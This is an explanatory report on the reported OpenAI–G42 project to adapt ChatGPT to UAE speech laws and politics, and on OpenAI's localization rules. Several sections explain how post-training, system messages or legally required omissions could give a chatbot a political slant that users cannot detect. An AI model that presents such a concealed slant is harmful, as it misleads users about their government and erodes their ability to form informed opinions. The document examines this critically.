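# Political line and speech restrictions in the UAE version of ChatGPT

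## What Semafor reported, and what has been announced since

The American company OpenAI is working with G42, an artificial intelligence company from Abu Dhabi, to adapt ChatGPT to the language, politics and speech laws of the United Arab Emirates. The project became public on 6 February 2026, when the news site Semafor described it. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates under hereditary rulers, and its president is the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate. One person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the country hoped the chatbot would take a political line in keeping with the monarchy's.

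Governments have long made American internet companies remove material. A content restriction does something similar to a chatbot, making it refuse a request or leave certain material out. Because a chatbot composes its answers, it could also be given a political line, which is a consistent slant in how it presents a government, its policies and its critics. A slant is harder for users to notice than a refusal, because a slanted answer looks like any other. The dispute over the UAE version is about whether a company can train a lasting slant into a chatbot, whether the slant would change what users think, and whether American firms serve people better by complying with state speech rules or by refusing. These questions depend first on what OpenAI and G42 were building, and there is less public evidence about that than much of the commentary suggests.

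### The February report

Citing "people familiar with the matter", Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT tuned to accommodate local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The headline was more cautious, with the two companies "in talks". Albergotti added that details were "still being worked out", which fits either description.

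OpenAI officials, whom Albergotti did not name, told Semafor that they were designing the tuned version for use by the country's government. This is the firmest statement in the article, but it is still ambiguous. It could mean an assistant for civil servants who draft letters and look up regulations, in which case a political line would reach people who already work for the state. It could also mean a chatbot that ministries offer to the public, which would bring that line to anyone who needs a permit or a school place.

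The claim about the monarchy comes from one person "who worked on the project". Albergotti did not give the person's employer or role, so the source may have worked for OpenAI, G42 or a contractor, and would have known different things in each case. Albergotti paraphrased the source, and the sentence describes something "the UAE" hoped for, which might mean a ministry, the president's circle or managers at G42. Nothing in the article indicates that OpenAI had agreed to the idea or begun to train for it.

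The claim has some support elsewhere in the article. The multiple sources for the article's opening sentence also listed "political outlook" among the things the version should accommodate. But that phrase could cover praise for the ruling family or something as mild as whether the chatbot writes "Arabian Gulf" or "Persian Gulf".

Albergotti's wording on content restrictions varies. His opening sentence treats speech restrictions as one of the project's purposes, but he later writes, without citing a source, that the finished product "may come with content restrictions". The later passage is more detailed and probably the better guide, and it leaves open whether there will be restrictions. He was more confident that the product would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect.

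Albergotti also described a second product, the ordinary global version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI will continue to offer in the UAE. It works there much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases, OpenAI plans to adapt answers to the law and tell users when a restriction applies. Albergotti named no source for this plan, but OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on localization from the same day, makes a similar promise in general terms. It mentions a pilot in Estonia but not the UAE.

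Albergotti gave a hypothetical example of such a notice. If an unnamed country prohibited the promotion of LGBTQ+ content in the future, a user there who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates that country's law. The example illustrates the global version of ChatGPT, not anything OpenAI was building for the Emirati government.

The article contains no comment from G42 or from the Emirati government.

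### How the retellings changed it

Other outlets picked up the story within days, and several stated its claims more firmly than Semafor had. The largest change came on the first day, in Sherwood News' *OpenAI may tailor a version of ChatGPT for UAE*. Its headline described a version "that prohibits LGBTQ+ content", and its text cited Semafor as reporting that a tailored chatbot would follow the "kingdom's" conservative laws, "such as disallowing discussion of LGBTQ+ content". Semafor's hypothetical example had involved an unnamed country, the global version of ChatGPT and a notice about the law. Sherwood applied the example to the UAE and the tuned version, and turned the notice into a ban on the subject. The UAE version may yet include such a restriction, but Semafor did not report one.

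Three days later the business technology site eWeek published a subtler rewrite, *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026). Albergotti had reported that the UAE hoped for a political line, but eWeek wrote that one person involved had stated that this was "a key goal". It also put quotation marks around Albergotti's paraphrase, which made his words look like the source's own. It changed restrictions that "may" come into ones the chatbot was "designed with". eWeek left out the government, the only user OpenAI's officials had mentioned, and referred to a market in its headline. It also described the partnership as exclusive, a word Semafor had applied only to its own scoop.

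Smaller shifts appear in *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, from the AI news site The Decoder, and in *OpenAI and G42 to build UAE-specific ChatGPT*, from People Matters, which covers the Middle East. The wording of the five accounts compares as follows.

| Account | Intended user | Content restrictions | Political line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | The UAE's government | "may come with" them | One person: the UAE "hopes" for it |
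| Sherwood News | Not stated | "disallowing discussion of LGBTQ+ content" | Not mentioned |
| eWeek | Not stated | "designed with" them | One person: "a key goal" |
| The Decoder | Not stated | "may include" them | One source: the UAE "wants" it |
| People Matters | The UAE government | "may incorporate content moderation policies" | "political outlook"; nothing on the monarchy |

Regional coverage errs in the other direction. People Matters kept the government as the intended user and kept the "may", but left out the remark about the monarchy, the most newsworthy sentence in the original. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI and G42 to develop UAE-specific version of ChatGPT* likewise wrote of "content moderation requirements" where Semafor reported speech restrictions. The editors may only have been saving space, but readers in New York and Dubai could have come away with quite different ideas of the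 same project. All of these accounts trace back to one article, so their number adds nothing to the evidence for a political line.

### How a company adapts a finished model

Albergotti reported that OpenAI does not retrain its models for each country, because the cost would be prohibitive. Instead, it adapts an existing model. The three common ways of doing this differ in what they can achieve.

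A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful assistant. Engineers show the model many questions with the answers they want, or let it produce several answers and reward the better ones. Each round slightly changes the numbers inside the model, called parameters. Fine-tuning is one form of post-training. It gives the model a general tendency rather than a list of rules, so a model trained on thousands of answers in a certain tone will usually keep that tone on questions that were not in its training.

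Albergotti wrote that OpenAI "adds new layers" to the model in this way. He may have meant it loosely, since ordinary fine-tuning changes existing parameters without adding any. Some methods do add a small component. In low-rank adaptation, for instance, engineers freeze a table of parameters, W, and train two thin tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. This is why a national version can be cheap for a company that already has the global model. OpenAI has not disclosed which method it would use for the UAE.

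The system message, a set of hidden instructions that the provider places before the user's question, requires no training. Instructions to answer in Emirati Arabic, use official place names or avoid a subject take effect at once, and the provider can rewrite them the same day.

A filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks the user's question, the chatbot's draft answer or both, and blocks or replaces anything in a forbidden category. Social media companies have used automated filters of this kind for years.

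Content restrictions can be imposed with a filter, a system message or post-training, but a political line requires a system message, post-training or both. If a user asks whether a government housing programme has worked, a filter can block the question or the answer, but it cannot write a favourable assessment. A system message can instruct the chatbot to stress the programme's achievements. Post-training can make the chatbot inclined to stress government achievements without any instruction, even on subjects its trainers never considered.

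Albergotti mentioned only post-training for the UAE version. His one concrete example, from a person at OpenAI familiar with the technique, was that small adjustments help the model make better use of the dialect samples already in its pre-training data. No one told Semafor that OpenAI had used post-training to instil a political line.

### G42, Sheikh Tahnoon and the money

A story about dialects and speech rules drew so much attention because of who runs and owns G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, as Albergotti noted, and he also runs the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. The company also has American shareholders. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board.

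OpenAI and G42 had by then worked together for some months. On 18 October 2023 G42 (2023) announced a partnership to bring OpenAI's models to organisations in the UAE and the wider region, with a focus on finance, energy, healthcare and public services. G42 would build the applications and supply computing capacity. In the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred to solutions "that resonate with the nuances of the region". He was thus already talking about local adaptation when the partnership began, though the announcement did not mention politics or speech.

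In May 2025 the two companies joined in a much larger project, a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described it as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build "sovereign AI", meaning AI over which a state has some control. According to the announcement, the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and the UAE would also invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

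MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has also invested in OpenAI itself. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, were its founding partners in 2024, and it invested in OpenAI that year, according to Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX participates in OpenAI’s record $6.6 billion fundraise*. That round valued OpenAI at $157 billion. MGX invested again in October 2025 through the share sale that Albergotti mentions, which valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

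When Albergotti's article appeared, Altman was seeking a further $50 billion, and Albergotti thought that capital from the UAE might prove crucial. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI closed a round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and named MGX among the investors that led it (OpenAI, 2026). Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reported that this was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX.

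The same man therefore advises the government that would use the chatbot, chairs the company that is helping to build it, and chairs an investor in the company that owns the model. This gives the Emirati side several ways to ask for a political line, but it is harder to say whether it gives them much power to insist on one. MGX was one of six co-leads in OpenAI's March round, which Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored, and OpenAI did not publish how much each invested. MGX also took part in a $65 billion round at OpenAI's rival Anthropic in May, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. None of these announcements links an investment to what a chatbot may say.

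### From February to December 2026

Four days after Semafor's report, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026), which runs the emirate's digital administration, announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 company. The partnership aimed to make Abu Dhabi the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, starting with software for procurement and personnel. Inception later renamed itself Inception42 and, in Campaign Middle East's *G42’s Inception rebrands to Inception42*, described itself as a "sovereign agentic AI deployer", meaning that it installs AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for customers who want to keep control of their data. OpenAI now does much of its business in the UAE through Inception42.

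In August OpenAI began to offer what it calls inference residency in the UAE, which means that the processors running the model to produce answers are inside the country. Only the United States and Europe had the same option, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. It is available to organisations that buy ChatGPT's enterprise or education editions or build on OpenAI's models directly, but not to people with ordinary accounts. G42 and Mubadala were already storing their ChatGPT data in the UAE.

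According to OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, customers could run only GPT-5.2 this way at the end of August. By late November, OpenAI offered the newer GPT-5.6 family instead. Some work, such as logging users in and routing their requests, may still take place abroad.

Running a model in Abu Dhabi determines where the computation happens and which authorities can reach the machines, but it does not change the model's answers. OpenAI's help page lists what the Emirati service lacks, including improved memory and search of OpenAI's internal index. The list does not include a content restriction or a separate Emirati model. A version tuned for the government would probably run on such machines, because the government wants to keep data in the country, but the same machines could equally run the global model.

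On 2 November 2026 Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who then watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a text from the state news agency WAM, gives their terms:

- Abu Dhabi's government and OpenAI are turning a set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.
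- The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, with Inception42 as a partner.
- Mubadala will use them, again with Inception42, to analyse investments and assess risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting the use of advanced AI in government, business and education across the UAE.

The first agreement gives the clearest picture so far of what government use of OpenAI's models involves. The emirate's agriculture and food safety authority is already running a pilot for food imports. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the official statement, reports that officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it and that they make the final decision. The computing takes place in UAE data centres. A political line would have little effect on such a system, since it checks whether food shipments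 meet import rules.

The five-year agreement covers education as well as government, the user OpenAI's officials had mentioned in February. A tuned ChatGPT would fit within it, and if the partners used a version with a political line in schools or universities, it would reach students as well as officials. The published terms do not mention such a version. They describe pairing OpenAI's models with Inception42's consultants and engineers to build products for large organisations.

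A few days later Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reported that a senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership had begun early in the year, which matches the date of Semafor's story. The timing alone doesn't show whether the project that Albergotti's sources described was an early form of what the two sides signed in November or a separate effort that ran alongside it.

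Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed the agreements while seeking another very large funding round, again with help from investors in the Middle East.

Coverage of the November agreements mentions neither a political line nor a version of ChatGPT tuned for the UAE. As of early December 2026, no later public statement about that version is known from OpenAI, G42 or the Emirati government, whether to announce its launch, deny the February report or declare the project over. The partners may have dropped the idea, absorbed it into the five-year agreement or delivered it without publicity, as suppliers of internal government software often do. The claim that the UAE hoped for a political line consistent with the monarchy's still rests on one unnamed person who spoke to Semafor.

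## Why the Emirati government wants a chatbot that follows national law and values

No Emirati official has publicly argued that a chatbot should take a political line, and the government has not explained why it might want a tuned ChatGPT. It has published an AI strategy, warnings about AI in the media and many laws on speech. These documents, along with Arab researchers' arguments for Arabic models, provide fairly strong support for a chatbot that handles the local language and obeys local law, but much less for one that favours the monarchy.

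### Language, values and territory

Officials talk about AI largely in economic terms. In late 2024 researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, visited the UAE and interviewed senior members of its government. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, the government wants a fifth of the non-oil economy to come from AI by 2031. Abu Dhabi also expects AI to speed up its own administration. According to the headline of Essaid's article about the OpenAI partnership, processing times would be cut "from days to minutes". Three days earlier *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the same Abu Dhabi newspaper, The National, said that "advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another".

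An assistant for Emirati officials needs good Arabic, which is harder for language models than the number of speakers would suggest. People write official documents in Modern Standard Arabic but talk, and often text, in regional dialects. *Why We Need Arabic Language Models* (Darwish, 2025) says good Arabic text is also scarce online. Kareem Darwish consults for the team behind Fanar, a Qatari model trained on more than half a trillion Arabic words. Global models are trained on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). Emirati Arabic must be scarcer still, since only about a million of the country's more than ten million residents are citizens.

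Darwish also argues that models trained mainly on English and other Western languages tend to reflect the assumptions of the societies that produced the text. On social relationships or political debates, he writes, they often give vague answers that overlook the Arab context. He sees this as a question of "cultural sovereignty". He counts Jais, an Emirati model, among the promising responses, but he works in Qatar and does not speak for the UAE. He gives no test results, and he asks for Arabic models rather than restrictions on what models may say.

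Shared values do not settle political questions either. The UAE and several allies cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, although Qatar is a neighbour with much the same language, religion and customs. A chatbot could respect all three and still describe the dispute in a way that one of the two governments disliked.

Emirati officials who discuss content and AI mostly talk about the media. In 2026 Jamal Mohammed Al Kaabi, secretary-general of the National Media Authority, told a meeting in Abu Dhabi that unified content standards had become increasingly necessary. Communicate's *UAE expands media standards campaign amid AI content growth* presents the authority's media standards campaign as a response to the spread of digital platforms and generative AI.

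The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Establishing and Regulating the National Media Authority* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. The new authority took over the work of the UAE Media Council and the state news agency WAM. One of its tasks is to "set and supervise the national media narrative", according to a legal summary, Mondaq's *UAE establishes National Media Authority*. This task comes closer to a political line than anything officials have said about chatbots, but it concerns the media.

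The remaining argument is that a state may apply its law to any service on its territory, as the UAE routinely does. The two telecom companies, Etisalat and Du, must block online content when the regulator asks, according to the UAE government's *Media regulation* page. In December 2025 the government announced a law on children's digital safety that covers platforms that operate in the country or target users there (*UAE issues law to protect children from online risks*, 2025). If a foreign broadcaster without an Emirati licence breaches the content standards, article 32 of the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (68) of 2024 Regarding the Executive Regulation* (2024) allows the regulator to complain to its foreign counterpart, sue the broadcaster or block it.

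Few governments would let a foreign company ignore their laws, so this argument is hard to reject in principle, but how much it justifies depends on what the laws forbid.

### What Emirati law forbids people to say

The main rules for online speech are in the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021), in force since January 2022. The penal code, *Federal Law by Decree of 2021 Promulgating the Crimes and Penalties Law* (2021), covers speech in any medium. The media law, *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* (2023), lists content standards for everyone who works in the media, and the UAE Cabinet's *Regulation of Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) sets a fine for each breach. The table lists the main bans by subject. A dirham (AED) is worth about 27 US cents.

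| Subject | Cybercrime law | Penal code | Fines under the media law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state and its rulers | Art. 25, mocking the state, its institutions or public figures, or damaging their reputation: up to 5 years and up to AED 500,000 | Art. 183, insulting the president: 15 to 25 years and a fine. Art. 184, insulting the state or its founding leaders: up to 5 years and at least AED 500,000 | Disrespect for the system of governance or for state policy: AED 50,000 to 500,000 |
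| Religion | Art. 37, offending Islam or other recognised religions: prison, AED 250,000 to 1 million, or both; up to 7 years for insulting God or the prophets, or for preaching another religion | Art. 370, raising doubts about the basic principles of Islam or preaching another religion: up to 5 years | AED 100,000 to 1 million |
| Morality | Art. 34, obscene material or anything that violates public morals: prison, AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both | Art. 362, promoting sin in public: at least 1 year, at least AED 100,000, or both | Violating public decency: AED 25,000 to 100,000 |
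| False news | Art. 52: at least 1 year and at least AED 100,000; double if it turns opinion against the authorities or comes during a crisis | Art. 217: at least 1 year and at least AED 100,000 | AED 10,000 to 100,000 |

The president has by far the strongest protection. Insulting him carries at least fifteen years in prison, while the penal code's normal maximum for deliberately leaving someone permanently disabled is seven. Article 222 sets a penalty of "temporary imprisonment", by default three to fifteen years, for publicly declaring hostility to the state or disloyalty to its leaders.

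In the UAE, even true criticism can be illegal. Article 25 of the cybercrime law bans publishing information or news to damage the state's reputation, and makes no exception for the truth. Article 20 sets life imprisonment for publishing ideas that aim at a change of regime or protest against its basic principles. Under article 28, publishing material that offends a foreign state brings at least six months in prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 500,000, or both.

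Abu Dhabi's judicial department has publicly repeated the penalties for insulting the state, Rasheed reported in *UAE clarifies harsh penalties for insulting state reputation and institutions*. The authorities also enforce such rules. They used the 2012 predecessor of the cybercrime law to sentence the human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison, according to ARTICLE 19's *United Arab Emirates*.

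The bans on religious speech cover preaching another faith and raising doubts about Islam, as well as insults. Another decree-law, from 2023, punishes blasphemy with at least one year in prison and a fine of AED 250,000 to 1 million, according to Legal 500's *UAE Introduces New Laws Against Religious Defamation and Extremism*. The UAE government's text of that law protects Islam, Christianity and Judaism.

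The rules on morality are the vaguest. The cybercrime law doesn't define "public morals" or "sins", and neither it nor the media law mentions homosexuality. A restriction on LGBTQ+ content like the one Sherwood News described would therefore have to rest on these general terms.

Article 52 covers false news and also reports "contrary to what has been announced officially". An accurate report may therefore break the law if the official announcement was wrong.

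The media law comes closest to requiring agreement with the government. Under article 17, everyone who works in the media must respect the state's system of governance and its "orientation and policy at the internal and international levels". The Cabinet's schedule sets a maximum fine of AED 500,000 for disrespecting state policy, five times the maximum for publishing false news.

Parts of these laws have changed since 2021. An April 2024 amendment rewrote article 21 of the cybercrime law, which covers terrorist groups, according to HAS Law Firm's *Combating rumors and cybercrimes*. Aletihad's *UAE Government issues Federal Decree-Law amending certain provisions* (2025) reported changes to the penal code in December 2025. The changes Arabian Business describes concern sexual offences and the suspension of sentences for crimes against state security. The penal code treats insulting the president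 as a crime against state security, so the amendment may allow some leniency, but nothing in the coverage suggests that it narrowed the speech offences.

The most specific official position on AI-generated content dates from September 2025. The Media Council, which the new authority has since replaced, declared that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval violates the content standards, according to Aletihad's *UAE Media Council warns against misuse of AI in harmful content* (2025). The council also treated the use of AI to spread misinformation, defame people or attack society's values as a media offence. It addressed social media users, media institutions and content creators, but did not mention the companies that make the AI.

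### Which bans could apply to a chatbot's answer

Most of these provisions assume a human author, and some are hard to apply to a chatbot's answer. Article 25 of the cybercrime law requires intent to mock or to damage a reputation. OpenAI would rarely have any intention about a single answer, so a user who posts the answer online is the more obvious offender. The penal code's article on insulting the president mentions neither intention nor publication. A satirical poem about him, written at a user's request, is probably among the riskiest things a chatbot could produce in the UAE.

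The cybercrime law has one article about software, Article 54. It sets a penalty of up to two years in prison, a fine of AED 100,000 to 1 million, or both, for creating or modifying an "e-robot" to spread false data in the country. The law defines an e-robot as a program that runs automated tasks quickly and efficiently, which is broad enough to include a chatbot. But the article requires intent to spread falsehoods, so a model's ordinary mistakes should fall outside it.

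Accurate answers could cause more trouble under article 52, for example if a user asks how many people died in a flood and the chatbot gives a newspaper's figure that is higher than the government's. The risk in answering questions about religion would depend much on the request. Explaining Christian doctrine to a student is hardly preaching, but a persuasive essay for conversion or against belief in God comes much closer to what articles 37 and 370 forbid.

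It is unclear whether the media law applies to chatbots. The law excludes private correspondence, which one person's exchange with ChatGPT resembles. But ChatGPT gives similar answers to anyone who asks, and the law's definition of media outlets extends to future technology "that may be integrated into the media sector".

Whether a chatbot counts as digital media matters particularly for the UAE version. Article 12 exempts the digital platforms of government bodies, schools and universities from licensing, but it holds all digital media activities to the content standards. If the regulator classed a ministry's chatbot as digital media, the chatbot would have to respect the state's policies at home and abroad. Under article 19 of the cybercrime law, the manager of a website that breaches the standards faces up to a year in prison, a fine of AED 30,000 to 300,000, or both.

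The authorities would have little need to prosecute anyone. Article 62 of the cybercrime law lets them order a company to correct, remove or block illegal content, regardless of what the company intended. Illegal content includes anything that would reduce public confidence in how a government body does its job. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of AED 300,000 to 1 million under article 53, and the attorney general can have a website blocked even if it operates from abroad.

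A company has three working days to object. If the authority does not reply within a week, the objection counts as rejected, and a federal court then hears any appeal in private. Under article 64, a company cannot use a contract or code of conduct that prevents it from complying as an excuse, so OpenAI could not rely on its published rules for its models as a defence.

A social network can obey a removal order by deleting a post, but to obey one, OpenAI would have to change how ChatGPT handles the whole subject. Emirati law is therefore enough to explain content restrictions in a local ChatGPT, even if nobody in the government had asked for them.

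These laws do not explain a political line so easily, because none of them requires praise, and a chatbot that declined to discuss the president would break none of them. But a chatbot can become slanted through omission alone. If it leaves out whatever might reduce confidence in a ministry and keeps everything else, its account of that ministry will be favourable, even if nobody trained it to be. Users could not tell unless the chatbot told them that something was missing.

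### Why the UAE does not rely on its own models

When Albergotti's article appeared, Issandr Amrani, founder of the Arab politics blog The Arabist, found it odd and asked why the UAE was not relying on the language models it had developed locally, "even if they are not as advanced". He offered no answer. His question is reasonable, because a government with its own models can train them as it likes without asking an American company.

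The best known is Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government. Falcon is an open-weight model, meaning the institute publishes its parameters and anyone can run or alter it. The version released in September 2023 had 180 billion parameters and was among the strongest open-weight models of its time, but its developers trained it mostly on English web text. They released the first version made for Arabic, with 7 billion parameters, in May 2025.

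Jais, named after the country's highest mountain, was designed for Arabic. The G42 company Inception, now Inception42, developed it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras. The first version came out in August 2023 with 13 billion parameters, and later versions have had up to 70 billion. Even Jais was at first trained on more English than Arabic, because there was not enough Arabic text.

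The same university and G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, designed for mathematics, science and programming. Its developers reported that it matched much larger models despite having only 32 billion parameters. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some of the test problems were also in its training data. The first version was not wholly Emirati because the developers built it on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For a second version, in January 2026, they used a base model that the university had trained itself.

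None of the three now competes with the leading American models, as Amrani had already assumed when asking the question. The gap matters more for the work Abu Dhabi has in mind than for simple conversation. An assistant that checks permit applications has to read long files, apply rules that refer to other rules and use other software without losing track.

Published evaluations of the Emirati models focus on mathematics, code, general knowledge and Arabic. No one appears to have published a test of how all three answer political questions about the UAE. Such a test might show whether Emirati developers already give their own models a political line, and so what their government might ask of OpenAI.

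The main obstacle to a better Emirati model is a shortage of Arabic text, which money cannot quickly fix. Darwish calculates that training even a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion words takes more than 220 of Nvidia's H100 processors for over a month. Most research institutions in the Arab world cannot afford that, but the UAE can. CSIS puts its total AI investment at many tens of billions of dollars, and possibly more than a hundred billion. Adapting ChatGPT partly avoids the shortage of text, because the model has already learned most of its abilities from other languages and needs comparatively little Arabic to apply them.

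The choice of an American partner also suits Emirati foreign policy. The UAE needs American export licences for the most advanced AI chips, and officials told CSIS that they accepted having to give up Chinese technology in this field in return. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.", said one government strategist. A G42 representative told the researchers the company was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion.

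The researchers remained sceptical, partly because G42's Chinese investments had reportedly moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. Their interviews took place more than a year before the ChatGPT project became public, so they explain the general preference for American technology rather than this decision. MGX's stake in OpenAI is consistent with that preference, since the UAE would be buying from a company it partly owns.

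The arrangement gives the Emirati government less control than it has with Falcon and Jais, which it could keep using whatever happened abroad. OpenAI can refuse a request, change its rules or withdraw a model. If a political line had been the main aim, Jais would have been easier to use, because G42 could have trained the line into it without negotiating with anyone. The two sides' decision to work on ChatGPT instead suggests that they cared more about what the model could do. But a government that wanted its line to reach many people might also have preferred the chatbot they already use.

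## Why OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to countries, and what its rules allow

How far OpenAI would go in meeting Emirati requests depends on why it makes national versions of ChatGPT and on the rules it has published for them. Those rules are fairly strict for the ordinary public ChatGPT but much looser for a chatbot that a government runs itself, which is closer to what OpenAI's officials described to Semafor.

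### The case for national versions

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May, about two weeks before it announced Stargate UAE. The programme offers governments help building data centres, a customized ChatGPT for their citizens and a national start-up fund financed by both sides. Partner countries also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. OpenAI aimed for ten partnerships in the first phase.

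In February 2026 OpenAI's officials spoke of a version for the government's use, but the programme the UAE had joined also offered one for "citizens". In its Stargate UAE announcement, OpenAI also said that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". People in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not explain what would change or whether the nationwide chatbot would be customized.

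OpenAI's main argument for national versions is that most countries have no good alternative. In its localization statement of 6 February 2026, OpenAI compares AI to electricity and says that only a few countries can develop frontier models, the most capable kind. The others have to adapt somebody else's. At a panel in May 2025, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, compared the arrangement to a car: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Fortune, 2025). He included countries that cannot afford data centres like the UAE's. The UAE itself fits the argument less well than most countries, since it has money, computing power and its own models, though not leading ones.

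OpenAI also presents localization as a response to demand. It writes that governments around the world consistently ask for sovereign AI that they can build with OpenAI, and that they want more than a translated system. OpenAI sells such systems, so it has an interest in reporting demand for them, though the Emirati government's plans make the claim easy to believe. Demand alone doesn't settle what OpenAI should provide. Its description of a locally relevant chatbot covers both using a local dialect and obeying a government's speech laws, which are very different requests.

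OpenAI's most ambitious reason for the programme is that it wants to spread "democratic AI" and give countries an alternative to authoritarian systems that help governments consolidate power. On this view, working with governments achieves more than shutting them out, because a government that OpenAI turned away would be unlikely to give up on chatbots. It could train any political line into an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen, which Emirati developers have already built on, with no outside company to object. In the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) also says it will operate within local legal constraints because it wants to serve all of humanity.

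This argument works only if the version OpenAI supplies is better for users than what they would otherwise get. OpenAI's examples of democratic principles include "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". A chatbot that favoured the monarchy would be hard to reconcile with that principle, whoever supplied it. OpenAI nevertheless chose the UAE, where hereditary rulers hold power, as the first partner in a programme "rooted in democratic values", a description that critics dispute.

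### Adding and eliminating

In October 2025, Kwon told WIRED how far OpenAI would go in adapting ChatGPT's answers: "We might add, but we're not going to eliminate."

Four months later, OpenAI said in its localization statement that content could be "omitted due to legal requirements". On the same day, Albergotti reported that OpenAI would tailor the global version of ChatGPT to Emirati law. Omitting a fact from an answer eliminates it for the reader, so OpenAI was planning to eliminate some content.

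OpenAI's rule for omissions that local law requires was probably already in place when Kwon spoke, which suggests that the company did not retreat over the winter. The rule appears in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes in that version, which concern mental health, emotional reliance on chatbots and instructions that reach a model through software tools, but they do not mention localization. The rule may date from 12 September, when OpenAI released an earlier version of the Model Spec and updated the OpenAI for Countries page to link to its principles for national partnerships.

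Taken literally, Kwon's statement was not true for countries whose laws prohibit certain content, including the UAE. He may have meant that OpenAI would not remove knowledge from the model itself, or that it would not remove material merely because a government disliked it. Both readings are compatible with the rules.

Adding material can also slant an answer. A chatbot could give a fair account of a border dispute and then add three paragraphs of one government's case. It would have removed nothing, but most of the answer would come from one side. OpenAI promises to identify any information it adds, so users should at least be able to tell which paragraphs were added.

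### What the localization statement promises

The central promise is that localization may affect a chatbot's language or tone but cannot change the "substance or balance of facts". The word "balance" makes this stronger than a promise of accuracy. A chatbot that listed every achievement of the Emirati health service and none of its failures would break the promise even if each sentence were accurate.

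OpenAI also promises that when ChatGPT omits information for legal reasons, the response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. A general warning in the terms of service would not be enough. Search engines and social networks have shown similar notices about removed content for years.

These two promises are in tension, because leaving out one category of facts changes the balance of the rest, even if the chatbot gives notice. The Model Spec handles this with an exception in its rule that localization "(except as it relates to legal compliance)" should never override any principle above the lowest level of authority. OpenAI's February statement restates the rule without the exception and covers legal omissions separately, in its next point. Someone who read only the sentence about the balance of facts would think that promise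 firmer than it is.

The exception is also as broad as the law it refers to. Interpreted broadly, the Emirati articles on the state's reputation and on contradicting official announcements could remove a great deal from an answer about the government. OpenAI does not require a law to meet any standard of free expression before its models comply. Under the Model Spec, compliance need only be consistent with the company's red-line principles, a set of commitments at the front of the document. How much is removed would depend largely on who at OpenAI interprets the articles and how cautiously, and the company has not explained how it makes such decisions.

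OpenAI's rules set some limits even where the law demands an omission. The model "must preserve user agency" and avoid undermining people's ability to form informed opinions. It will still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse a request where the red-line principles require it. For example, if ChatGPT left out an unofficial death toll after a flood, it should still warn the user about a dangerous road.

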